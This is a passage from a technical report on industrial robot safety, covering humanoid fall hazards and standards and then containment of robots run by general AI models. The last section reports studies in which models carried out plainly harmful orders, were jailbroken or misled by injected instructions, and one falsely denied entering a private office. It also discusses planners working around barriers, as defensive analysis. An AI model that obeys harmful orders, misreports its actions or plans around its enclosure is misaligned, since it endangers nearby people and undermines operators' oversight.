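Security updates conflict with change control. Installing one immediately puts untested software into use, while waiting for a full set of tests leaves a known weakness open. Keeping the planner separate from the safety controller helps, because a planner update that can't alter the controller needs only a short check of gates, communications and restart. For an update to the safety controller itself, the site can update one truck, repeat the detection and stopping tests, and then update the rest. If attackers are already exploiting the weakness, disconnecting the remote link is usually a better temporary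 measure than skipping the tests.

The 2025 edition of R15.06, the US standard for fixed industrial robots, adds cybersecurity considerations, according to ANSI. The EU Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of interventions in software that matters for their safety. That log is useful only if someone compares it with the site's list of approved changes, because any logged change missing from the list is one that nobody approved.

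## Humanoid and other self-balancing robots

Most of the safeguards described so far cut a machine's drive power, and the machine then brakes and stays where it is. A two-legged humanoid stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls if a protective stop cuts their power.

Self-balancing robots need power to stay upright, which is a problem for both segregated and shared sites. On a shared floor, a stop meant to protect someone nearby can make the robot fall on them. Inside a fence, a technician can't simply disconnect a standing robot before working on it, because it will fall.

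### How far and how hard a humanoid falls

The average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE. Nearly all humanoids have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

Suppose such a robot topples like a stiff, evenly weighted pole that pivots at its feet. Its centre of mass starts about 0.8 m above the floor, so the fall releases

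E = m × g × h = 66 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.815 m ≈ 530 J

When the robot falls, its head lands 1.6 m from its feet at nearly 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. The fall takes about 1.2 s from a starting lean of 5 degrees.

That is nearly eight times the energy of the 1,500 kg truck in the earlier examples moving at 0.3 m/s. If a person lying on the floor absorbed all of it over 10 cm, the average force on them would be 5.3 kN. A standing person would probably experience less force, because the robot would hit them before reaching full speed or knock them aside. A real robot may buckle at the knees and land closer to its feet, but one carrying a box at arm's length could reach further than the pole.

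A speed limit does little to reduce the danger of a humanoid falling. The robot has 33 J of kinetic energy when walking at 1 m/s and 8 J at 0.5 m/s, but a fall releases 530 J at either speed. Slow travel is a major protection against a truck whose detection is muted, whereas with a humanoid it reduces only the harm from walking into somebody.

The next table compares a wheeled robot with a humanoid, both moving at 1 m/s with a response time of 0.3 s. The wheeled robot brakes at 1 m/s², while the humanoid loses power and falls forward.

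| | Separation from a person standing still | From a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wheeled robot brakes | 0.8 m | 2.9 m |
| Humanoid falls | 1.9 m | 4.3 m |
| Humanoid falls with a load that adds 0.5 m of reach | 2.4 m | 4.8 m |

The figures in the last column are somewhat conservative, because a robot that topples in mid-stride lands sooner and leaves the person less time to approach.

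A humanoid can also fall sideways, across the half metre of clearance that lets a person stand beside a passing truck. In the middle of a 2.5 m aisle, it could reach the racks on either side as it fell, so nobody could stand next to it out of reach.

Fences also need to be stronger or farther from the robot. A low truck can run right behind a 1.8 m fence, but a humanoid there could fall against the panel. If a 1.63 m robot toppled towards a 1.4 m fence from half a metre behind it, its head could end up over the top.

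### Stopping without falling

A humanoid therefore needs a way to stop that keeps its motors powered, at least for a while. The simplest way is to stand still under power, but then the balance control becomes part of the safety function. On a truck, that function consists of a scanner, a controller and brakes. A standing robot also depends on its balance sensors, leg motors and battery, and a failure in any of these can make the robot fall.

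Balancing robots are also harder to monitor. A safety controller can check that a powered arm is stationary and cut its power if it moves. A balancing robot makes small movements all the time, so a controller with too strict a limit on movement would cut the power and make the robot fall.

Sitting or kneeling is better if people will stay nearby. Lowering the centre of mass from 0.8 to 0.4 m halves the energy of a fall and shortens its reach. But getting down takes time, and the robot can still topple on the way. If a stationary robot needs 2 s to kneel, a person can walk 3.2 m in that time. The fall reach adds another 1.6 m, so a light curtain would have to be about 4.8 m from the robot's feet. In a smaller cell, the gate should stay locked until the robot is down.

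Brakes on the joints could hold the robot's posture after a power cut. They help only while its weight is over its feet, so they wouldn't stop a robot from falling if it lost power in mid-stride.

On a flat floor, the best choice is often a humanoid upper body on a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power, because this design removes most of the hazard. Legs are worth their extra risk mainly where there are stairs, steps or other obstacles that wheels can't manage.

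Maintenance procedures have to change too. The technician should have the robot sit, or support it with a frame or hoist, before isolating its power. Recovery drills should cover a robot that has frozen upright, because someone may have to secure it while it can still fall.

### Why existing standards don't suffice

In 2025 ISO members considered a proposal for a new standard, which MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, circulated for comment. The proposal gives a reason why each of the three nearest standards falls short:

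- ISO 3691-4 excludes self-balancing robots from its scope.
- ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their integration, but not the risks that come from moving around.
- ISO 13482 doesn't address robots in industrial environments.

A site could try applying ISO 10218 to the arms and borrowing clearances from ISO 3691-4, but those clearances assume a machine that stays upright. ISO's draft standard for industrial mobile robots also excludes self-balancing ones.

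The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes humanoids, four-legged robots and balancing wheeled robots. In June 2026 the standard was at stage 30.20, meaning the responsible committee had begun consulting on a draft.

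The first part of the standard, which has not yet been published, applies only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It doesn't cover freezers, underground work or robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so a humanoid may fall outside its scope whenever a remote operator steers it through a difficult job. A second part will cover integration. Until that part is published, a site will have no matching standard for fitting a self-balancing robot into its own layout and tasks.

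Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* expected the ISO standard to be published in 2026 or 2027, which looks optimistic. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to mid-2028. After the committee stage, the draft still needs a wider ISO vote and final approval. DIN, the German standards body, already lists a planned European version.

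Novanta describes a debate within the group about how prescriptive the rules should be. The aim is to define the safe outcome and let manufacturers choose how to reach it. That makes sense while designs differ so much, because a rule requiring kneeling would be useless for a robot that can't kneel. But buyers then have to judge whether a manufacturer's evidence is good enough. A standard test, such as cutting the power mid-stride and measuring how far the robot reaches as it falls, would make that easier without dictating a design.

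For now, the closest American guidance is R15.108, a voluntary technical report that gives a method for analysing the hazards of legged and balancing robots. According to Robot Today, a robot that falls can hit someone, drop its load, or damage its lithium battery and start a fire. A 23 kg load held a metre up adds about 220 J to the energy of the fall. The fire risk is a reason to keep people away from a fallen robot until someone has checked the battery.

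### Contact limits in ISO 10218:2025

ISO 10218 is still relevant to a humanoid's arms and hands. Its 2025 edition includes the safety requirements for collaborative applications that used to be in ISO/TS 15066, including the contact limits mentioned earlier (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025).

The new edition also applies the term "collaborative" to an application, which includes the task, the workspace and the way people work there, rather than to a robot. Previously, according to Robot Today, a manufacturer could declare a robot collaborative because of features such as force-limiting joints. But a robot that is safe when handing over cardboard boxes may be unsafe when handing over a sheet of metal in the same spot.

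This is a sensible change, but it makes a general-purpose robot harder to approve, because the robot's main attraction is that it can switch tasks, and each new task may need another assessment. Even changing the robot's hand is enough to alter the result. A force of 100 N produces a pressure of 4 N/cm² when spread over 25 cm² of a padded paddle, but 100 N/cm² through a 1 cm² claw tip.

Falls are a bigger problem for the contact limits. A humanoid whose arm stays within a limit of a few hundred newtons in every test can still exceed that limit more than tenfold by falling on someone. Certifying the arm for contact therefore doesn't show that people can safely work where the robot could fall on them.

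### China's humanoid standards

China is moving faster, but its published standards address a different problem. Regulators approved the first six national standards for humanoids in October 2026, effective 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements for the whole robot, perception, decision-making, motion control and manipulation, and the sixth covers simulated testing. The motion-control and manipulation standards are voluntary, according to 金融界's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

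E Lei, whose centre in Beijing led the drafting of the motion-control part, explained some of the numbers in an interview, 千龙网's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026):

| What the standards cover | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Recommended top speed near people | 0.5 m/s |
| Stable walking speed, unloaded on a flat floor | At least 1 m/s |
| Updates on the robot's own posture and joints | At least 200 per second |
| Time to calculate whole-body movement | At most 20 ms |
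| Success in grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% |

Most of these figures measure whether a robot can do useful work. E Lei says that a robot with fewer than 200 updates a second can barely move. A 90% success rate is a minimum for performance, and a robot that makes 100 grasps an hour can meet it while failing ten of them, possibly dropping some of the objects.

The interview calls 0.5 m/s a safety "red line", though it is only a recommended speed. The limit helps if a robot walks into someone, but not if the robot falls.

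China's mandatory safety standards for humanoids are only at the planning stage. The industry ministry (工业和信息化部, 2026) asked for comments on plans for nine mandatory national standards, including one on the electrical safety of humanoids, in a notice dated 2 December, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*. The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December. The plans also include mechanical safety and ethical design, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* by the Xinhua reporters 周 and 张 (2026). The ethics standard would require users to confirm intimate physical contact and each robot to have a unique code that nobody can alter. For a factory, the mechanical standard will probably matter most, especially if it covers falls.

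Robot Today's claim that China has "full" coverage of humanoids seems premature. It is based on a framework that the ministry released in February 2026, but in August the ministry was still proposing to formulate at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

China's draft guideline defines humanoids partly by their human-like form, whereas ISO 25785-1 classifies robots by how they stay upright. A four-legged inspection robot would therefore come under the ISO standard but not China's humanoid standards, while a humanoid on a wide, stable wheeled base would come under China's standards but not ISO's. ISO's criterion is more useful for deciding how far away people should stand.

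The February framework also grades a robot's intelligence on five levels. A robot keeps the same grade wherever it works, whereas under ISO 10218 safety depends on the application. A buyer outside China could use the grade as background, but would still have to assess the task and the floor.

### Humanoids at work now

Agility Robotics, an American company, has a longer commercial record than most makers of humanoids. Its robots work at nine customer sites, including those of the parts maker Schaeffler, the logistics company GXO and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm. All its models before Digit 5 had to operate behind physical barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

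Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is designed to work near people without barriers. It uses AI algorithms and new sensors to detect people, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes around a corner. A robot that can fall should get low before someone reaches it, although the headline makes this sound like a flaw.

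Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours of robot operation. Nearly all of them must have come from earlier models behind barriers, so they provide little evidence about how safe Digit 5 is among people. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate would be about 46 per million hours. The hours would be better evidence of how often the robots fall, if Agility publishes that figure.

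*我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (周, 2026) reported in June that several appliance makers in China already use humanoids in their factories. It doesn't describe how those factories keep people and robots apart, so it isn't evidence for either segregation or shared space. Xinhua reports that the government wants to be able to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026. If factories reach that scale on time, the robots will be at work before the mandatory mechanical safety standard is ready.

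The three ways of using a humanoid near people place different demands on it:

| Arrangement | What the robot must do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behind a barrier | Stay inside, even when it falls | Someone has to go in when it fails |
| In a cell that stops it when a person enters | Sit or stand still before the person is within reach | A power cut still makes a standing robot fall |
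| Among people | Detect everyone, keep its balance and get down safely | A fall can happen with someone in reach |

A cell that stops the robot when a person enters is a reasonable intermediate step. The robot can use the space again as soon as the person leaves, and the site can collect data on stops and falls before anyone works beside the robot. The restart should still follow the rules for a fenced zone, including a check that the cell is empty.

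### The case for leaving the cell

Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, argues that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure (presumably in feet). The enclosures alone would take up about 2,800 m². Barriers also limit which tasks a robot can take over from people, since much warehouse work happens where people are walking.

The floor-space argument against fencing humanoids is weaker than the argument about tasks, because several robots can share one fenced area. Prather and Keller point out that humanoids can't match conventional automation at fast, precise or heavy work. Behind a fence on a flat floor, a purpose-built machine will often do the job better, without the risk of falling over. A humanoid makes most sense in places designed for people, where a fall is also most likely to hurt someone.

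Agility also has a commercial reason to remove the barriers. It had revenue of about $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025, and it now reports about $300 million in multiyear orders. Its safety claims may still be right, but buyers should ask for test results rather than rely on a launch video.

In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to start leaving their cages within 18 months, by about April 2028. ISO 25785-1 would arrive a few months later on its three-year timeline. Koetsier also argues that a polished demonstration reveals nothing about rare, messy situations. This is sound, since a few dozen clean acceptance runs can't rule out rare failures either. Koetsier cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who wants manufacturers to show how they learn from each failure, though iMerit may benefit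 from that advice.

In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, safety engineer Prather ranks stability as the first safety concern and says that robots must measure, monitor and manage it in real time. He wants one group of standards bodies to define how to measure stability and another to specify how a robot should behave when it starts to lose it. For public places, Prather and Keller also want an accepted safety standard before humanoids work around untrained people. The same condition would make sense for a factory that brings in temporary staff or lets visitors onto the floor.

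Research alone won't fill the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of which dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed standards or cybersecurity.

Until ISO 25785-1 is available, a site that wants to remove a barrier could ask the manufacturer for four things:

1. **A fall rate per operating hour**, with the load, floor surface and definition of a fall. If a robot falls once in 10,000 hours, a fleet of 50 running 6,000 hours a year will fall 30 times. If someone is within reach 5% of the time, that makes one or two dangerous falls a year.
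2. **A demonstration of every kind of stop.** The protective stop, the emergency stop, a lost radio link and a low battery should each leave the robot sitting, kneeling or otherwise stable.
3. **A measured fall reach** after a complete loss of power, with the largest load and the arms extended. Marked walkways and workstations should be outside it wherever the layout allows.
4. **Contact measurements** for each hand and task, kept separate from the evidence about falls.

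A humanoid's emergency stop needs more thought than a truck's, which people can press without wondering what happens next. If the robot has trapped somebody's arm, cutting its power could bring 66 kg down on them, while a slow, controlled descent could keep the arm trapped for longer. The manufacturer should be able to say which of these the button does, and staff should practise the rescue before they share a floor with the robot.

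## Containing robots run by capable AI models

A robot's actions depend on the software that plans its work. More and more robots use general AI models for this, the same kind that answer questions and write code. A site that fences off such a robot is using a safeguard that engineers developed for much simpler machines.

Those safeguards rest on four assumptions, which people seldom write down because pallet trucks and welding arms fulfil them anyway:

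- The machine has a narrow task, so an assessor can list what it will do.
- It doesn't plan a way around a barrier.
- It can't operate gates or tools.
- When it fails, the cause is a fault or a misjudgement, such as a worn brake or an out-of-date map.

### How a general model controls a robot

A general model usually processes camera images, picks the next step and passes it as an instruction to a second program that drives the motors. This second program is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and an instruction into movement.

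In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on legged robots and an arm, mostly in simulation. They found that a model's score depended as much on the robot's body and the connection to it as on the model. When models had to direct the arm's movements themselves, the best completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. On a subset of those tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it had a cursor that reported the object and distance at a chosen point.

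A site therefore can't approve a model once and leave later additions unreviewed. A new tool or controller may change the robot's abilities more than a new model would, so it belongs in change control along with changes to scanner fields and routes.

Newer models can do more. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, then succeeded in 61 of 100 new episodes.

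### A task that changes with a sentence

In that test, Astra played melodies on a toy piano, added numbers on an abacus and fitted parts onto carts from a conveyor, all without a failure. An assessor can list the movements of a pallet truck but not those of a robot like this, because its next instruction may be for a job that no one has assessed.

A site can restore much of the narrowness by restricting the robot to jobs on a fixed list. The list has to be in the software that passes on orders, because the model would have to interpret a list in its instructions.

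Robots also seem to succeed more often at narrow jobs. Google reported a 96% success rate in a pick-and-pack pilot at Mercedes-Benz, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). That is well above Astra's 61%, though Astra's figure comes from ten varied tasks in simulation rather than from a factory.

### Planning around a barrier

A pallet truck waits when it meets a closed gate, but developers of general robot models are working towards machines that keep trying when blocked. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes Google's planning model for robots as able to adapt when something goes wrong and to retry failed steps. A robot can treat a closed gate as a failed step and look for another route to its sample rack. It can do this without any wish to escape, because its buyers wanted a robot that works around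 problems.

The models that Berman and colleagues tested were bad at finding a way around barriers. In one course, invisible walls blocked the direct path to a visible goal, so the model had to find another route. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored only 3%. By November, every model that Artificial Analysis tested could walk a humanoid robot to its goal in every navigation episode without displacing a package. The two tests are too different to measure progress, but a site shouldn't count on models planning poorly for long.

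Playground, a company that ranks robot models, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that relative capability on its index rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the twelve months before. It also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

### Gates and tools

General models still handle objects clumsily. In Artificial Analysis's test, they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese financial news report on another simulated contest, reports that four leading models all scored below a specialised control program at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until it was instructed to hold the handles.

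This clumsiness is a poor basis for a safeguard, because a general model can call on a specialised program. Berman and colleagues point out that a model needs only a competent controller to act capably in the world. Developers are also working on tool use. *Google unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for factory humanoids* (Daws, 2026) reports Google's claim that its November release helps robots handle everyday tools. Designers should therefore assume that the robot can do anything its arm and hand have the strength and reach to do.

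That assumption causes a conflict at the emergency exit, because a latch that opens at once from the inside can't also keep a robot in. As in other fenced zones, opening the door should stop the robot.

### Harmful orders and false reports

In September 2026 the evaluation group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three models controlled real robot arms and received plainly harmful orders, such as stabbing a baby doll or putting a screwdriver into a toaster. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task.

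GPT-6 Astra attempted the harmful act in 97 of 100 trials and Claude Fable 5.1 in 80, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report. Astra completed the act in about 60 trials and Fable in 34. The third model, the open VLA MolmoAct2, refused nothing but completed the act in only six. The headline of Downing (2026), *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, uses Astra's figure, not an average across the models.

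All of this could happen with every part working, because the arms moved as the models directed and the models mostly followed the order.

Google has published a much better figure for its Gemini 4 Argon, which EconoTimes reports resisted 99.5% of attempts on a new Google benchmark for "jailbreaks", meaning attempts to talk a robot's model into misuse. RoboHarm didn't include Argon, so the results don't contradict each other. But one attempt in 200 still succeeded, and deliberate misuse isn't the only source of harm. In *LEASH*, Huang (2026) tested Argon, Astra and four other models on 105 tasks, 13 of them with physical robots. Besides deliberate misuse, the tasks covered hazards that arise mid-job, flawed plans and injected instructions, which reach the model through its inputs but don't come from its operator. The six models generally had high harm rates.

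A robot's account of its own behaviour may also be wrong. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text but did much worse when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had.

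The researchers designed these scenarios to bring out failures, so the percentages are weak evidence of everyday failure rates. The office result still matters for anyone who draws zones on a floor plan. The record of where a robot has been should come from fixed sensors or the safety controller, never from the robot's own report.

### Keep the stop independent of the planner

On a warehouse truck, the scanner and safety controller stop the truck regardless of what the route planner commands. This separation is the industrial lesson that carries over best to robots run by general AI models, and it is more important when such a model replaces the planner.

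Google's own documents support keeping safety systems separate from the AI model, although one of them could give the opposite impression. In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's limits, Google DeepMind tells users not to use it for safety-critical work, where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the report on an earlier version, likewise describes separate low-level safety systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls a safe stop of this kind a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. Given Google DeepMind's restriction, however, a buyer should treat the model's stop as an extra layer on top of a rated one.

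No one has shown that a general model can meet PL d, the ISO 13849-1 performance level that allows one dangerous failure in a million hours. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced Google's ASIMOV-2.0 safety tests, treats compliance with ISO 13849-1 as something AI systems will reach once developers have closed several gaps. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, every leading model broke physical constraints at least 30% of the time in those tests. Google reports large gains since then, but reaching PL d from a 30% failure rate would take far larger ones.

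Slow responses are also a problem. Berman and colleagues found that a model typically took 5 to 15 s to respond when its input included one or two images. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 2.5 to 7.5 m in that time, compared with 15 cm if a scanner and controller respond in 0.3 s. ER 2 is much faster. On a test of finding when an event happens in a video, it was off by 0.96 s on average. If it recognised an approaching person that late, the person would have walked another 1.5 m.

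Huang's remedy for the high harm rates is three gates at which a second model reviews the task, then each action, then each irreversible step. The gates reduced harm for all six models and added little time, so they are worth having. But the planner and the gates share one safety policy, so a hazard missing from that policy could get past all three.

Suppose a planner proposes a harmful action once in 100 jobs, and a reviewer misses one harmful action in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, one job in 10,000 ends in harm. If the reviewer instead misses half of the planner's harmful actions because both fail to recognise the same dangers, one job in 200 ends in harm. A scanner is unlikely to share the planner's mistakes because it only measures distances.

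A site can test the separation by disconnecting the model and sending the controller arbitrary movement commands. The robot should still stop for a test piece and stay within its speed and force limits.

### Physical limits, including what the robot can pick up

A written rule such as "lift no more than 5 kg" works only if the model reads it, remembers it and judges the weight correctly, whereas a motor too weak to lift more than 5 kg enforces the limit regardless. Berman and colleagues call for better ways to give models physical access "with clear limits", so that a system can affect some objects and not others. Much of this needs no new technology and can be done with a shorter arm, a mechanical stop on a joint or a locked cabinet.

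Industrial limits on force, speed and reach also apply to a robot that uses tools, but they cover only part of the danger. Several RoboHarm tasks involved heat, electricity or chemicals, which are dangerous regardless of how hard the arm can push. With less than a joule, a robot can press a switch that turns on a 2 kW hotplate, which releases 120 kJ in a minute, about 70 times the kinetic energy of the 1,500 kg truck at 1.5 m/s. The energy assessment therefore has to include everything within reach that the robot could pick up, open or switch on.

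### Lost signals, entries and restarts

A robot whose planner runs in a distant data centre stops getting new plans when the network fails. Pulling the network cable won't stop every robot, because some run their models on board. Google's On-Device 2 model, which Parada describes, runs on the robot itself so that it can work without a connection. Wherever the planner runs, the safety controller needs to send the robot the same continuous permission signal that it sends to trucks behind a fence.

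People will probably have to enter these cells often. If a robot attempts 20 jobs an hour and succeeds as often as Astra did in simulation, it will fail about eight of them. If one failure in ten needs a person, someone will have to go in about every 77 minutes. At the Mercedes-Benz pilot's 96% success rate, someone would go in about every 12 hours. Most of the deaths and injuries behind fences described earlier happened during such visits, so limiting the robot to a narrow range of jobs may protect technicians more than improving the fence.

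Current robot models depart furthest from industrial practice in how they restart. Hansen and Xu report as an achievement that ER 2 "autonomously resumes work only once the area is clear". A fenced zone shouldn't allow this kind of automatic restart. The model's cameras may miss somebody behind a bench, and in the RoboColiseum contest noisy or partly blocked images lowered every model's score. A person outside the cell should restart the robot with a key or button, and the model should have no command that does the same thing.

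The restart should also cancel the unfinished job. In the Western Australian near miss, driverless trucks drove forward because their last command was still pending. A general model may still hold a plan of many steps that it made before a technician rearranged the room.

### What a fence doesn't enclose

A fence can contain a truck because the truck can act only through its body. A robot run by a general model can also act through its network connection. ER 2 can call Google Search or any other function a developer gives it, and can coordinate several robots. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on AI agents that operate robots, predicts that such agents may soon be able to use any physical robot and any device connected to the internet. It also notes that slow thinking and limited internet speeds still hold them back.

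If the model controlling the robot in the cell can also send commands to a conveyor, a door or a second robot outside, the fence encloses only one of the machines the model controls. The site also needs to restrict the model's connections to a list of permitted devices and commands. Each of those devices needs its own safety function, just as the robot does.

People can also carry out a model's plans. A technician who receives a message that the hatch has jammed may fetch a tool, move a sample or open a gate. This is usually what the site wants, but it also means a mistaken plan can take effect outside the cell through the technician, and no interlock covers that.

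Industrial safety calculations assume that failures occur at random. If a gate switch fails once in 10,000 entries and a truck passes the gate in one minute out of 100, the two coincide about once in a million entries. This estimate is correct only if nothing makes the coincidence more likely. A planner that keeps trying alternatives until one works may reach rare combinations much more often than chance would, even if it has no harmful aim.

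The injury records include workers who entered without locking out, trucks that restarted and maps that were wrong, but no machine that pursued a goal against its operators. The 2026 tests described here mostly found obedience to bad orders, poor perception and false reports, which are different problems. Decades of experience with fences provide good evidence about faults and shortcuts but almost none about a capable system that works against its enclosure, so a fence's accident record is not proof that it would contain such a system.

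### Enclosed until proven safe, or shared to find out

A software update can't undo physical harm such as a chemical spill or a cut hand, which is one reason to keep these robots enclosed until they are shown to be safe. Supporters of enclosure can also cite most of the results above. Popular AI argues that a model's refusals are a weak physical boundary and that the machine itself needs limits. Bhamidipaty and colleagues conclude that a model's good behaviour in text can substantially overstate how safe it will be in a robot, and they call for more work on safeguards.

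The case against containment starts with the usefulness of robots that work among people. Parada describes Google's goal as AI that "can work alongside humans", and Agility's Diez makes a similar argument for humanoids on commercial grounds. A robot that can follow any instruction is worth most where people are working and needs keep changing. Containment also limits the evidence about safety, since a robot behind a fence never encounters passers-by. Simulations can be used to find kinds of failure, but not to measure how often a tired picker will step backwards into a robot's path.

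Both sides need to say what "proven safe" refers to. For the planner, evidence goes out of date faster than a site can collect it. Playground found that nine of the ten highest-ranked robot models had come out in the previous three months. A fleet of 20 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, accumulates 30,000 hours in three months. Zero injuries over those hours would show only that the injury rate is below about 100 per million hours, and much of the count starts again when a new model arrives.

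A safety controller that stays the same through every change of model accumulates operating hours over years, and engineers can calculate its failure rate beforehand. The more practical condition for removing the fence is therefore that the controller's limits hold whatever the planner commands. A light, slow robot with rated personnel detection and nothing dangerous within reach could then share a floor with trained staff, even if no one fully trusts its planner. A robot that handles blades, heat or chemicals should stay enclosed, because the danger can continue after the robot stops, as with a chemical spill.

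Enclosed operation can also produce better evidence than a count of hours without incident. A site can log every activation of the safety function and every planner request outside its job list, and it can use moving test pieces in place of people. If these events become more frequent after a model update, the site finds out before anyone is beside the robot. Advocates of shared space are right that test pieces don't behave like colleagues, which is a reason to follow the enclosed period with a small trial among trained staff.

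### A laboratory cell, safeguard by safeguard

Berman and colleagues consider laboratory automation a plausible use for a stationary arm controlled by a language model. Suppose a laboratory used a mobile manipulator instead, in a cell measuring 6 by 5 m. The robot weighs 200 kg with its arm and carries sample plates between an incubator, a centrifuge and a microscope. A general model plans the work and a VLA moves the arm.

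At 0.5 m/s the robot has 25 J of kinetic energy. If it pinned someone with the same 10 cm of compression as in the earlier examples, the average force would be 250 N, compared with 1 kN at 1 m/s. The lower speed limit is therefore well worth the lost time in a room this small. With a response time of 0.3 s and braking at 1 m/s², the robot stops in 0.8 s, during which a person can walk 1.3 m. An arm that reaches 0.8 m increases the distance needed to about 2.1 m. Keeping the robot that far from the gate would waste much of the cell, so the gate stays locked until the robot has stopped.

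| Safeguard | Assumption it rests on | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-height panels with a small hatch for plates | The arm can't break a panel or reach a person through the hatch | Compare the panel's rated load with the robot's greatest force; measure the reach |
| Gate that locks from outside and stops the robot when someone opens it from inside | Only the safety controller can release the lock | Review every command available to the model |
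| Scanner and safety controller at PL d | They work in the same way whatever the planner commands | Repeat the stopping tests with arbitrary commands |
| Limits on speed, grip and reach | The danger comes from the robot's own movement | List everything it could pick up, open or switch on |
| Locked cabinet for blades and hazardous chemicals | Staff lock it after use | Check it before every restart |
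| Continuous permission signal | Everything dangerous in the cell stops without it | Cut the signal while all the machines are running |
| Restart key outside the cell | The person using it knows that the cell is empty | Require a look inside, without relying on the robot's report |
| Fixed list of jobs | The jobs are safe in any order | Assess sequences as well as single jobs |
| Connections only to the three instruments | The permitted commands can't do harm | Review the list whenever an instrument's software changes |
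| Staff act only on work orders from a supervisor | People check the model's requests before acting on them | Include such requests in drills |

The check should reveal that the permission signal doesn't account for the centrifuge rotor, which keeps spinning for some time after its power goes off. Either the gate has to stay closed until the rotor stops, or the centrifuge needs a lid that stays locked until then.

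The job list also takes more work than its length suggests, because whether a job is safe can depend on the job before it. Heating a sample, for example, may be safe only if the robot has not just sealed it. With twenty jobs, there are 380 ways for one job to follow a different one. *ARC* makes a related point about tests of AI models, which don't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The laboratory can cut the work by dividing the jobs into groups and requiring a person to approve any switch between groups.

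The panels and the speed limit will work equally well after the model is updated. The job list, the connections and the staff rule need a review with every update, because they depend on what the model can work out and how persuasive its messages are. If the model reports a jammed hatch, the technician should stop the cell, take the key and inspect the hatch, however sensible the suggested repair sounds.
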